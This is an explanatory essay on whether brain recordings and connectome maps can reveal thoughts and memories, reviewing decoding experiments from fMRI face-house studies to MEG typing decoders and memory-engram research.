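The prediction of behaviour from beliefs is different from what happens in most brain-recording experiments, where a decoder predicts what a volunteer saw or was doing. Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022), in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, ask when such an experiment deserves to count as mind reading. They think the idea fascinates people because it promises access to thoughts without words or other conventional signs. They give four conditions:

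1. The experimenters discern mental content.
2. They do so from a prediction about some property of the experimental condition, such as which picture the volunteer saw.
3. During testing, the prediction does not rely on the volunteer's deliberate use of conventional symbols.
4. The algorithm that computes the prediction takes only neural data as input.

The ban on symbols excludes a device that turns silent speech into text by detecting electrical signals in the muscles of the face and neck. It also excludes a proposed method for paralysed patients, who would answer "yes" by counting backwards from 100 and "no" by imagining a calm lake. Although a scanner could distinguish the two from brain activity alone, the method is excluded because patient and doctor would have agreed on a code beforehand. The restriction to neural data excludes a decoder that uses reaction times, which may be shorter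 when people press a button for a familiar object. Both restrictions apply only to testing, so experimenters may ask volunteers anything while training the decoder.

Rathkopf and colleagues then describe the simplest experiment they can think of, loosely modelled on a 2001 study by Haxby and colleagues. Volunteers see pictures, half of faces and half of houses, in random order, and press a button to say whether each picture repeats the one before. They mostly get this right, which shows that they are paying attention. A scanner measures activity in many small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels, and a decoder learns which patterns of activity go with each kind of picture. In later sessions, with the same volunteers and similar pictures, the decoder predicts the kind of picture correctly more than 90% of the time.

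A decoder can succeed even if no single voxel distinguishes faces from houses, as Tong and Pratte (2012), in *Decoding Patterns of Human Brain Activity*, explain. Suppose two voxels give these readings:

| Picture | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 1 minus voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Face | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Face | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| House | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| House | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| House | 1 | 2 | −1 |

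Each voxel's readings rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the picture, so a high reading in either voxel alone is weak evidence of which picture was shown. The difference between the two readings, however, separates the pictures perfectly. Real decoders often do the same thing with dozens to thousands of voxels, by giving each voxel a weight, adding up the weighted readings and outputting "face" if the total is above a threshold.

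This experiment recovers very little information. With two equally likely answers and 90% accuracy, and as many mistakes about faces as about houses, each prediction provides

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

or about half of one yes-or-no answer. Rathkopf and colleagues find the result underwhelming too. But it meets their conditions, so they count it as mind reading and conclude that neuroscientists have been reading minds for about twenty years.

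### Brain reading and mind reading

Tong and Pratte imagine a volunteer in a scanner looking at paintings from the Musée d'Orsay while a computer works out from her brain activity which one she is looking at. They argue that this would be brain reading rather than mind reading, because anyone could get the same answer by looking over her shoulder. A scientist could also get it from the activity of her retina, which would respond to the painting even if she were in a deep coma.

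They then imagine that she looks at a blank screen and pictures one of two paintings she has just seen. The computer announces, with 85% confidence, that she is picturing the one with the white horse. Tong and Pratte think this better deserves to be called mind reading, because the information is "fundamentally private and subjective" and the only other way to get it would be to ask her.

Rathkopf and colleagues reject both tests. If information were fundamentally private, they argue, nobody could check that a decoder had got it right. The experimenter could ask the volunteer, but her answer would use conventional symbols. They take "private" too strictly. Tong and Pratte plainly mean information that an onlooker could not get without the volunteer's help. The experimenter could write down the decoder's prediction before asking her, and use her answer only to check the prediction, which the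 ban on symbols seems to allow.

Their objection to the over-the-shoulder test is better. An onlooker could guess a thought by luck, so the test cannot require that guessing be impossible. It could require that a correct guess be very unlikely, but any exact threshold would be arbitrary. The test could instead require that the label for the thought come from the volunteer's brain and not from the experimenters. But then someone would have to translate what was in her brain into English, and several translations might be equally defensible. Rathkopf and colleagues conclude that some cases of mind reading are better than others, and that there is no sharp line between mind reading and brain reading.

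The distinction is useful even without a sharp line, but the retina example is still a problem. A decoder that identified paintings from the retina of a comatose patient would predict from neural data alone, without symbols. Only the requirement that the experimenters discern mental content would exclude it. In the face-or-house experiment, the experimenters have good reason to think that the volunteers are aware of the pictures, because the volunteers are awake and press the right buttons. This evidence comes from watching what people do, which is how everyone else learns about minds. The decoder's accuracy shows that brain activity carries information about the picture, and the behaviour supports the further claim that the volunteer has a face in mind.

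### Degrees of proficiency

Rathkopf and colleagues suggest comparing experiments along four dimensions. They leave out accuracy because some experiments have already reached its upper limit, and because it is a fair basis for comparing decoders only when they do the same task.

Granularity is how finely a decoder distinguishes between possible contents. Picking the right photograph out of 1,000 is more impressive than picking it out of 500, but it yields only one more bit if all the photographs are equally likely. A thought can always be more specific than the options a decoder chooses between. Someone who looks at a chair may think that it is a chair, that it is a Barcelona chair, or that Mies van der Rohe designed it in 1929, and a decoder that can only tell chairs from tables can't distinguish these thoughts.

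Generalizability is how far the test can differ from the training while the decoder still succeeds. A child who has only seen small dogs and recognizes a Great Dane has generalized further than one who already knows other large breeds. In one experiment described by Rathkopf and colleagues, researchers trained a decoder on data from blind people and used it to identify the kinds of sounds that sighted people were hearing. The experiment used only four categories of sound, which illustrates how improving on one dimension can mean doing worse on another.

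Thoughts depend least on a stimulus when people's minds wander without any prompt from the experimenters, but it is then hard to check whether a prediction is right. Rissman and colleagues partly solved this problem by having volunteers wear cameras for three weeks. They later showed each volunteer photographs from that volunteer's camera and from other people's, and could tell from brain activity, with nearly perfect accuracy, which scenes the volunteer had lived through. The photographs were still prompts, but the difference in brain activity depended on the volunteer's memory rather than on anything visible in the pictures.

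A decoder is independent of background knowledge to the extent that it doesn't rely on information its designers built in. Rathkopf and colleagues compare a decoder that does rely on such information to a psychic who asks a client about someone with a very common name. If a decoder has banks' usual opening hours built in, it might report that Ruth believes the bank closes at five whenever she thinks about the bank. It would often be right, but it would have read only that she was thinking about the bank.

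### What a successful prediction shows

In 2015 the neuroscientists Kay and Naselaris raised a problem they called representational ambiguity. A decoder might be able to tell from activity in a brain region whether a person is watching an action film or a romantic comedy, even if the region does not represent film genres. Action films may have more visual energy, and the region may respond to that, or to some other difference that nobody has thought of. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* similarly concludes that such decoders are not a reliable guide to which information the brain uses in a task, or where that information is.

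Rathkopf and colleagues reply that Kay and Naselaris want to understand what brain regions do, whereas a mind reader only wants to know what somebody is thinking. A mind reader could learn this without knowing what the regions do, and explaining how the brain works may be the harder task. Rathkopf and colleagues also doubt that each region represents only one recognisable property.

The reply meets the demand for a theory of brain function, since people can tell from a blush that a friend is embarrassed without knowing anything about blood vessels. But it does not remove the doubt about content that the film example raises. If the decoder responds to visual energy, it will classify a slow action film as a romance, and its successes will depend on which films the experimenters happened to choose. Even when it is right about the film, the viewer may be thinking about something else, such as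 whether they locked the car.

A mind reader therefore needs evidence that the prediction still matches the thought when the thought and its usual accompaniments occur separately, but does not need to know what the region is for. Experimenters could match the two film genres for visual energy, or show the same ambiguous scene to people who believed it came from different genres. If a decoder was trained to detect Ruth's belief about the bank from recordings made on afternoons when she was rushing to get there, it might have learned only to detect hurry. The experimenters should test it on a day when she is rushing for a train, and on another when she knows the bank closes at five but has no reason to go.

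## Whether a static map of a brain shows what it knows

Decoders work from recordings of a living brain, whereas a connectome comes from a dead one. A connectome shows which neurons connect and roughly how strongly, but not the other things that affect what they do. Anyone using a connectome to learn what an animal knew would have to find out how much those omissions matter.

### The missing threshold

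Take again the unit with two on-off inputs, here called A and B, that both have a weight of 1, and treat it as a neuron that fires if its total input is above a threshold. What it computes depends on where the threshold lies:

| A | B | Total | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Silent | Silent |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Fires | Silent |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Fires | Silent |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Fires | Fires |

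The neuron computes OR with a threshold of 0.5 and AND with a threshold of 1.5. The wiring map is the same in both cases because it shows two equal connections but no threshold.

An experimenter can tell the two apart with one recording by turning on A alone and seeing whether the neuron fires. Turning both inputs on or both off would reveal nothing. If the neuron drives a second neuron that fires whenever it does, recording from the second neuron gives the same answer.

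Suppose a circuit has 100 neurons, each with two possible thresholds that the map doesn't show. The same map would then fit 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different circuits, but a hundred well-chosen yes-or-no tests would identify the right one.

### Students and teachers

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in larger networks. They used one artificial network, the teacher, to stand in for a brain that someone has mapped. A second network, the student, had the same connections as the teacher but not the same cell properties. In a simple network of this kind, the output of neuron i is

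rᵢ = gᵢ f(wᵢ₁r₁ + wᵢ₂r₂ + … + bᵢ)

where the bias bᵢ does the work of a threshold and the gain gᵢ scales the output. The student starts with every weight w and has to find the g's and b's. For 1,000 neurons that means 2,000 unknown numbers, whereas a student without the map might also have to find up to a million weights.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar adjusted the student network until it reproduced the activity of a sample of the teacher network's neurons, then compared the activity of the remaining neurons. They report in their preprint, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, that the connections alone often did not determine the activity, even in networks that performed a specific task. Recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity. Students without the connectome failed to predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

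The number of neurons they had to record depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the neurons are doing. If the activity of a thousand neurons always rises and falls together, one number describes them all, so recording any one of them is enough to know what the others are doing. The teachers included networks based on two real fly circuits, one that controls movement in the larva and one that tracks which way the adult is facing. The theory also indicates which neurons are most worth recording, much as the OR/AND neuron was worth testing with only one input on.

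These results assume that the student has the right connections and the right kind of equation, and lacks only the cell properties. Using an artificial network as the teacher guaranteed this. In a real brain, neurons might also influence one another by routes missing from the map, and then no choice of thresholds would make the student correct.

### Signals outside the wiring of a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a good place to look for such routes because biologists have had a map of its nervous system since 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel through the worm's nervous system. They engineered worms whose neurons could be switched on with light and glowed when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron in a worm's head for a fraction of a second and watched which others responded.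 With 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. By strict statistical criteria, 1,310 of these pairs were functionally connected, meaning a signal reliably reached the second neuron by some route.

Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs counted as functionally unconnected, and some neurons responded strongly to others that, based on the wiring, should have sent them almost no signal.

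A signal can also take indirect paths, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network from the connectome, using gene activity to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. They scored the simulation's predictions with a standard measure of fit:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0. When the team instead chose the strengths and signs of the existing connections to best match the measurements, the fit improved but was still poor.

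This is partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release. Fewer pairs were functionally connected, and the signals matched the wiring somewhat better, though still not well. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. They responded strongly in ordinary worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. Searching the whole atlas, the researchers found 53 pairs that seemed to communicate only outside synapses.

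Some of the mismatch may come from the simulation's assumptions about timing and other cell properties, which a connectome leaves out. The wiring data also came from other worms. The engineered worms were unhealthy, crawling at a fifth of the normal speed or less, and the team immobilised them for the recordings. Neuropeptides may matter less for fast signals in a mammal, because they would have further to drift. But the directly wired pairs with no detectable effect are a problem for inferring function from wiring, whatever the simulation assumed.

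Still, a connectome is only part of a brain's static structure. Most of the 53 pairs produce a matching peptide and receptor, and a map that included molecules could show both. Such a map might also show thresholds, which depend partly on proteins in the cell's membrane. The worm is therefore good evidence that wiring alone does not determine activity, but much weaker evidence that a complete snapshot would not determine it.

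### A fly's visual system and an assumed task

A map of part of the fruit fly's visual system was much more successful. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used it in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* to model the pathways that detect motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, all based on electron microscopy. They assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties, and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. This left only 734 unknown numbers, for how quickly each type of cell responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types.

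Lappalainen and colleagues found these numbers without using recordings of neural activity. They assumed that the circuit's task is to detect motion, and trained the model to estimate the movement in film clips. Because different settings might work equally well, they trained 50 versions and concentrated on the best ten. They then compared the simulated neurons with real ones from 26 earlier studies.

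The predictions largely agreed with those studies. Some fly neurons respond more when a patch of light gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. Experimenters had established which change 32 cell types respond to more, and the typical prediction across the models was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 cells as the ones that respond to movement in a particular direction. Some predictions were wrong, such as how a cell type called Tm4 responds to brief flashes.

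The model needed both the map and the task to predict activity well. A version with the full wiring but random cell properties still predicted which cells respond more strongly to brightening, but did badly on the direction of motion. A version with the task but only a list of which cell types connect predicted activity poorly.

Even together, they left some ambiguity, like that of the OR/AND neuron but on a larger scale. One kind of T4 cell, T4c, responds to upward movement in a real fly. It did the same in some of the 50 models, but it preferred downward movement in others and had no preference in a third group. The average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, a spread of about 1%, so the models with the right preference did only slightly better. A single measurement of T4c in a living fly rules out the two wrong groups and also settles the preferences of Mi4 and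 Mi9, two other cell types that feed into T4c.

The fly model may have succeeded partly because its neurons have few connections. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated one network as the brain, gave a second network the same connections but not their strengths, and trained it on the same task. When each network had 10% of the possible connections, the activity of matching neurons typically correlated at 0.85. With 80% of the connections, the correlation was 0.38. When they also gave the second network rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every connection density.

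Randi and colleagues also asked a harder question, which was how strongly each neuron affects every other neuron. Most of the fly comparisons concerned what kind of stimulus a cell prefers. The fly researchers also knew what their circuit was for, and the task they assumed in their model supplied much of the information missing from the wiring. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, describes a simulation built from a connectome as a twin of the wiring, run with assumed dynamics, rather than a twin of the living brain.

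Success at the task is weak evidence that a model has the right wiring. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, compared the fly network with copies in which some connections had been swapped without changing how many inputs and outputs each neuron had. After five training steps from comparable random starting points, the average error was 0.516 for the fly's wiring and 0.517 for the altered copies. An earlier comparison had seemed to favor the real wiring because both networks started with settings already trained on the fly's connections, and because the connections were scrambled more crudely. Dhiman's swaps changed at most a third of the connections, and training lasted no more than ten steps. The study also did not compare the simulated neurons with real ones, so it does not undermine the predictions of Lappalainen and colleagues.

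The need for a task is a more serious problem for anyone trying to read a particular person's memories. All healthy fruit flies detect motion, so the researchers could assume the task without knowing anything about the fly whose brain they used. But not all people share Ruth's belief that the bank closes at five. To find it in the same way, an investigator would have to train a model of her brain to answer questions as she does, including questions about the bank. The investigator would then be supplying the answer that the map was supposed to provide.

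### Recovering a pattern from its connections

A memory might nevertheless leave a mark on the wiring that someone could read directly. In a classic model of memory, neurons that are active together strengthen their connections. Write xᵢ = 1 if neuron i is active in the memory and xᵢ = −1 if it is not, and set the weight between neurons i and j to

wᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ

Suppose four neurons store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). The weight between the first two neurons is 1, as is the weight between the last two, and all other weights are −1. Someone who has the weights can see that the neurons form two groups, but cannot tell which group was active, because the opposite pattern, (−1, −1, 1, 1), produces the same weights. In a larger network, they could guess that the smaller group was active if they knew that memories usually activate only a small minority of neurons.

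Goldt, Krzakala and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity*, worked out when several patterns stored in a large network can be reconstructed from its connections. To make the model more like a brain, they added random noise to the weights and removed all the negative connections and the weakest positive ones. They also devised an algorithm that estimates the original patterns from the remaining connections, but it has to be given the learning rule, the amount of noise, the cut-off for removing connections, and how likely a neuron is to be active in a memory. The patterns are also random and unrelated to one another, which real memories probably are not.

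Neuroscientists do not know the brain's learning rules nearly this well. Even if they did, the algorithm would produce only a list of neurons that had been active together. The list would show which neurons hold a memory but not what the memory is about. To learn that it was about a bank, an investigator would also need to know what those neurons respond to, either from recordings or by tracing their connections back to the senses.

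### What memories change in a mouse

In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025), Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues looked for the physical marks of a real memory. They gave mice mild foot shocks in an unfamiliar box, which teaches mice to fear the box. They genetically labelled the neurons active around that time with an enzyme that electron microscopes can detect. A week later, they imaged a small block of each animal's hippocampus, a region important for forming memories. Each block contained about 200,000 synapses. The main comparisons used three mice that had received shocks and two that had only visited the box.

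The labelled cells did not connect mostly to one another, despite the slogan that neurons that fire together wire together. About 85% of the synapses from labelled axons went to unlabelled cells, and unlabelled axons had a similar pattern of connections. Most axon endings contact a single spine, a small bump on the receiving dendrite, but some contact several, and these were about 1.6 times as common on labelled axons as on unlabelled ones. The synapses of labelled axons were also larger. The team found neither difference in the mice that had not received shocks.

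These are differences between groups, and they say much less about any one synapse. The typical spine volume was in the ratio of 3.2 to 2.4 for labelled and unlabelled axons that contacted unlabelled cells. The sizes varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.78 on a logarithmic scale. If we use the curves that the team fitted, the chance that a random spine from the first group is larger than one from the second is

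Φ( ln(3.2/2.4) / √(0.71² + 0.78²) ) ≈ 0.61

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. A coin toss would give 0.5. The same calculation for the size of the axon endings gives about 0.70. Someone without the labels could do better by averaging over many synapses on the same axon, but the team did not try to identify the labelled cells from their structure alone.

The experimenters also did not try to tell what the mice remembered, and they already knew that the memory was of a particular box. Others have activated labelled cells and made mice behave as if they remembered something, which is good evidence that such cells matter to the memory. But activating a memory does not require knowing how to read it. Large synapses and branching contacts might look much the same if the mouse had learned to fear a different box.

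### What neuroscientists expect

Neuroscientists disagree about whether a static map of a brain would be enough to read its memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2024) surveyed 312 of them, 33 from a group that had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 from a wider group. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, rather than finer molecular details. But only 46% agreed that one could in principle read a specific, non-trivial memory from a static snapshot of a brain, while 32% disagreed. The hypothetical snapshot included individual biomolecules, so it would contain far more than any existing connectome.

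The survey then asked how likely it was that a brain preserved with chemical fixatives and deep cooling would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median is a poor description of what most respondents thought. The median was 30% among memory specialists and 50% among the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

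When asked what else a reader might need, 47% chose recordings of changing neural activity and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. Only 5% chose quantum-level properties, which suggests that few neuroscientists share Bohr's worry. The respondents gave a 40% chance that someone could in theory build a working digital copy of a brain, with its memories, from a structural map and general data about the species, and a 62% chance if recordings from that individual were added. This fits Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that a few recordings can add a great deal to a map.

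Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the others the researchers contacted took part, though the invitation did not reveal the specific questions. Two of the three authors have positions in organisations that preserve brains or bodies, and another such group funded the research. The survey is useful evidence that the field has no consensus, but the percentages summarise opinions about an experiment that nobody has done.

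### A prize, and a test that would settle the matter

Aspirational Neuroscience, a community of neuroscientists, has offered $100,000 to anyone who can decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connections. The prize was still on offer in late 2025, according to Brain Inspired's podcast episode *BI 227 Decoding Memories*, in which five experts discussed the problem. *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* (Middlebrooks, 2025) dates the episode to 17 December. The community also gives awards for research that brings the goal closer, even if it doesn't decode a memory. *Nominations for the 2025 Memory Decoding Prize* (Carboncopies Foundation, 2025) announced a discussion of candidate papers for one of these awards.

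In an overview of its awards, the Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) called the existing evidence that connections and synapse sizes store memories "nowhere near sufficient". It suggested a mouse's fear of a sound as a simple memory to decode. To turn this into a decisive test, experimenters could teach each mouse to fear one of eight tones, play it the other seven equally often without shocks, and confirm that it had learned. They would then map its brain and give the map to a second team without revealing the feared tone. That team could study maps and recordings from other mice, including mice whose tones it knew, but could have no recordings from the mice in the test. If the team guessed, it would identify the correct tone for at least six out of ten mice only about once in 2,000 attempts.

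This would show that a static map can distinguish among eight known options. A maze would be a harder test. If a route involves ten choices between left and right, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes, and the second team would have to identify routes that none of its training mice had learned. The team would need to understand how the brain represents a sequence of turns, because it could not match each new map to one it had seen before. It might be cheaper to begin with fruit flies, since they can learn to avoid particular smells and researchers have already mapped whole fly brains.

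Failure would be harder to interpret, because the team might have had the right information and not known how to use it. An experiment that added or erased a memory without changing the connections or the sizes of the synapses would be stronger evidence against the connectome. Giving the same team more information in stages would also help. If the team failed with the wiring alone but succeeded with a map of molecules as well, the memory would still be readable from static structure. If it succeeded only after receiving a brief recording from each living mouse, the map would have lacked something the team needed, much as the map of the OR/AND neuron lacks a threshold.

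## What recordings from living human brains reveal

Researchers who try to read the thoughts of living people work from recordings of brain activity. Besides functional MRI (fMRI), which measures a slow blood-oxygen signal, they use two faster methods that need no surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the brain's electrical activity produces around the head. Both can track changes from one millisecond to the next, but each sensor picks up the combined signal of a great many neurons. Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) explain in *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* that MEG locates activity better than EEG because the skull distorts magnetic fields less than voltages. But MEG needs a large scanner in a magnetically shielded room.

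Surgeons can get closer to the neurons by placing electrodes on the brain's surface, a method called electrocorticography, or by inserting them into the brain. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four paralysed people who had arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Each electrode is 1.5 millimetres long and detects the spikes of neurons near its tip.

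### From an active region to a mental process

For many years researchers interpreted such recordings one region at a time. Pictures of frightened faces reliably activate the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. Learning, surprise and attention also activate it, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out, so its activity alone does not show that someone is afraid. Neuroscientists call inferring a mental process from brain activity "reverse inference".

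Bayes' rule shows how much the activity is worth as evidence. Let M mean that the mental process is present and A that the region is active. Then

P(M | A) = P(A | M) P(M) / [P(A | M) P(M) + P(A | not M) P(not M)]

Suppose the region is active in 80% of cases with the process and 30% of cases without it, and the process is present in 20% of all cases. In 1,000 scans, 200 people would have the process, and 160 of them would show activity. Of the other 800, 240 would show activity as well. Only 160 of the 400 active scans would therefore come from people with the process:

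P(M | A) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.40

The activity doubles the probability from 20% to 40%, but the conclusion is still more likely to be false than true. A more selective region would help much more than a more responsive one. If the region were active in only 5% of cases without the process, the probability would rise to 80%. If it were active in every case with the process but still in 30% of cases without it, the probability would be only 45%.

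The American psychologist Russell Poldrack criticised reverse inference on these grounds in 2006. *When fixing problems kills personal development* describes a well-known example. Early experiments found that the anterior cingulate cortex responds to conflict between competing responses, and many papers then took activity there as a sign of conflict. Later work showed that mental or physical effort also activates the region, even without conflict. The calculation above shows that reverse inference can still provide weak evidence, so the researchers who concluded that all reverse inference is invalid went too far.

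Decoders improved on inference from a single region because they use a whole pattern of activity, which can be far more selective, and because experimenters measure how often the decoders are wrong. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* describes the further step of training a decoder on many studies at once, so that it has to distinguish a mental process from many alternatives, not just the one or two in a single experiment.

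The base rate still matters. Suppose a decoder detects 90% of thoughts about banks and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no such thought. In a laboratory where half the trials concern banks, 90% of its detections are correct. If Ruth thinks about her bank during one minute in a hundred, and the decoder checks every minute of her day, only about 8% will be correct.

Levin and Aharon (2011), in *What's on Your Mind?*, argue that reverse inference can never achieve a research goal that behavioural methods cannot. They reason from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role rather than its physical make-up. Researchers do need behaviour to learn which brain states go with which thoughts. But a decoder calibrated this way may still be informative when the person does not act, because an instrument calibrated under one set of conditions can work under others.

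### Training and testing a decoder

Kwon and colleagues' experiment illustrates the usual procedure. One man lay still in an MEG scanner and imagined saying the digits from zero to nine over 12,000 trials. The researchers used 10,000 trials to train a small artificial network, adjusting its weights until its outputs matched the known digits. They used another 1,000 to compare versions of the network and kept the last 1,000 for the test. The network's output was correct in 22.6% of the test trials. Guessing would average 10% and rarely exceed 13%, so luck does not explain the result.

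A decoder can score well on such a test without detecting inner speech. Slow changes in the body make recordings taken close together in time similar, which can inflate the score if test trials fall between training trials. Kwon and colleagues avoided this by setting aside whole runs for the test. A more serious problem is that each digit stayed on the screen, always in the same typeface, while the man imagined saying it. The decoder may have picked up his visual response to the digit instead of his inner speech.

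*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Csaky and colleagues recorded one person's brain activity with both EEG and MEG and tried to identify which of five words the person was reading or imagining. When the person read the words, the decoders were right 30 to 40% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and the useful signal came mostly from visual areas. When the person only imagined the words, the decoders did essentially no better than chance.

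Some decoders can also use timing to identify text, because they take in a series of short recordings, each aligned with a word or a keystroke, and the spacing between them may be informative on its own. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tests for this by replacing the brain recordings with artificial signals that keep only the alignment. If a decoder still does well, it has been relying on the timing.

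### What the language model supplies

*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) describes a decoder that produced continuous passages of text from fMRI, which is much too slow to separate one spoken word from the next. The researchers scanned three volunteers while each listened to about 16 hours of stories, then used the recordings to build a model of each volunteer that predicted how the brain would respond to any given wording. When the program decoded a new story, a language model proposed possible next words, the brain model predicted the response to each, and the program kept the versions whose predicted responses best matched the real recording.

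The output usually differed from the story in wording but often kept some of the meaning. When a speaker said that she did not have her driving licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not started learning to drive. The decoder also worked to some extent when volunteers silently told themselves short stories they had prepared. Other groups have since applied the idea to MEG. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026), for example, describes a decoder that estimates the meaning of a whole sentence at once instead of word by word.

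Any decoder of this sort combines two sources of information:

P(sentence | recording) ∝ P(recording | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first factor on the right comes from the brain, and the second from a language model that estimates how likely people are to produce each sentence. Suppose a recording of Ruth fits "the bank closes at nine" three times as well as "the bank closes at five", but the language model rates "five" as twenty times more likely. The decoder will favour "five" by about seven to one, despite the recording. On average the language model improves the output, because most sentences are ordinary. It does the most harm with unusual thoughts, which are also the hardest for other people to guess without a decoder.

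A study of typing by researchers at Meta shows how much each source contributes. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, recruited 35 skilled typists in Spain, who read a short Spanish sentence, waited a second and a half, and typed it from memory without seeing the letters appear. Their decoder, Brain2Qwerty, works in three stages. One network estimates each character from half a second of brain activity around the keystroke, a second revises the estimates using the rest of the sentence, and a language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia corrects the result. These are its outputs for a sentence that means "the benefit outweighs the risks":

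| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Brain activity around each keystroke | EL GEFEDISIO SUIERA NOA RIESTII |
| With the rest of the sentence | EL GENEFICON CUPERA LOS RIESGOO |
| With the language model | EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS |

With MEG, the first stage alone misidentified 52% of correctly typed characters, and the second stage reduced this to 38%. The complete system's error rate was 32% in the 2025 preprint. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) reports an error rate of 29% on average and 18% for the best participant in the version that *Nature Neuroscience* published in 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives the published error rate for EEG as 65%.

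The test sentences were not in the training data, and Lévy and colleagues kept similar sentences together so that they were not split between the two sets. The system did worse on words absent from its training data, getting 68% of their characters wrong even before the language model was applied. Timing explains little of the system's success. In the test with artificial signals, *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* reports that accuracy, averaged equally over all characters, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, where chance is 3.45%.

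However, the signal comes mainly from the control of the fingers. Brain2Qwerty's wrong letters tended to be close to the right ones on the keyboard. A camera pointed at the keys would have recovered the text more accurately. The experiment is an advance for people who might one day communicate this way, but the decoder recovered sentences that the volunteers were already typing.

Meta's next version relies more on the language model. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed 22,000 sentences in total, and fine-tuned a large language model as part of the decoder. The decoder got 39% of words wrong on average, but for the best participant, half the sentences contained at most one wrong word. The Next Web (2026) compares the last stage to a phone predicting the next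 word. *Text without typing* reports that the character error rate of the part that reads the brain signal also fell with more data, from about 50% with 20 hours of recordings to about 25% with 90 hours, so the improvement did not come from the language model alone.

Marquardt and colleagues separated these contributions more carefully in a study of silent reading. One person read Sherlock Holmes stories for 49 hours, one word at a time, with 19 EEG electrodes on the scalp. The typeface, size and colour changed at random so that the decoder could not rely on how a word looked. For each recording, the decoder ranked 512 candidates, and the researchers counted how often the correct word came in the top ten. They then subtracted the decoder's score when its predictions were shuffled.

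When all the candidates came from the same passage, a simple decoder that did not use context beat the shuffled score by 7.5 percentage points, and a version that used context beat it by 7.8. Of those 7.8 points, 2.7 came from the word's position in the text, without any brain data. The context version's overall gain was larger, at 19.8 points, but 5.9 of those points remained when the researchers swapped each word's recording for that of another word in the same stretch of text, so they came from following the topic.

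A small but real signal about individual words remains. Some of it is probably visual, since removing the four electrodes over visual areas cut the gain by about a third. The figures may be somewhat too high, because Marquardt and colleagues chose the best versions of the decoder using the same data they reported results on. The gain roughly doubled with ten times as much training data and showed no sign of levelling off.

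### Imagined words

Unlike reading and typing, which leave a trace on a screen or keyboard, imagined speech need not leave any trace outside the brain, so decoding it comes closer to what Tong and Pratte would call mind reading. The clearest results come from electrodes inside the skull. The blog post *„Čtení myšlenek“?* by Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka (2026) describes a *Nature Neuroscience* study, *A neural architecture for imagined and overt speech motor dynamics*, of nine patients who were having surgery for brain tumours. A decoder using electrodes on the surface of the brain identified which syllable a patient was imagining with a median accuracy of 80.4%, against 16.7% by chance, which was about as accurate as when the patients spoke aloud (78.3%).

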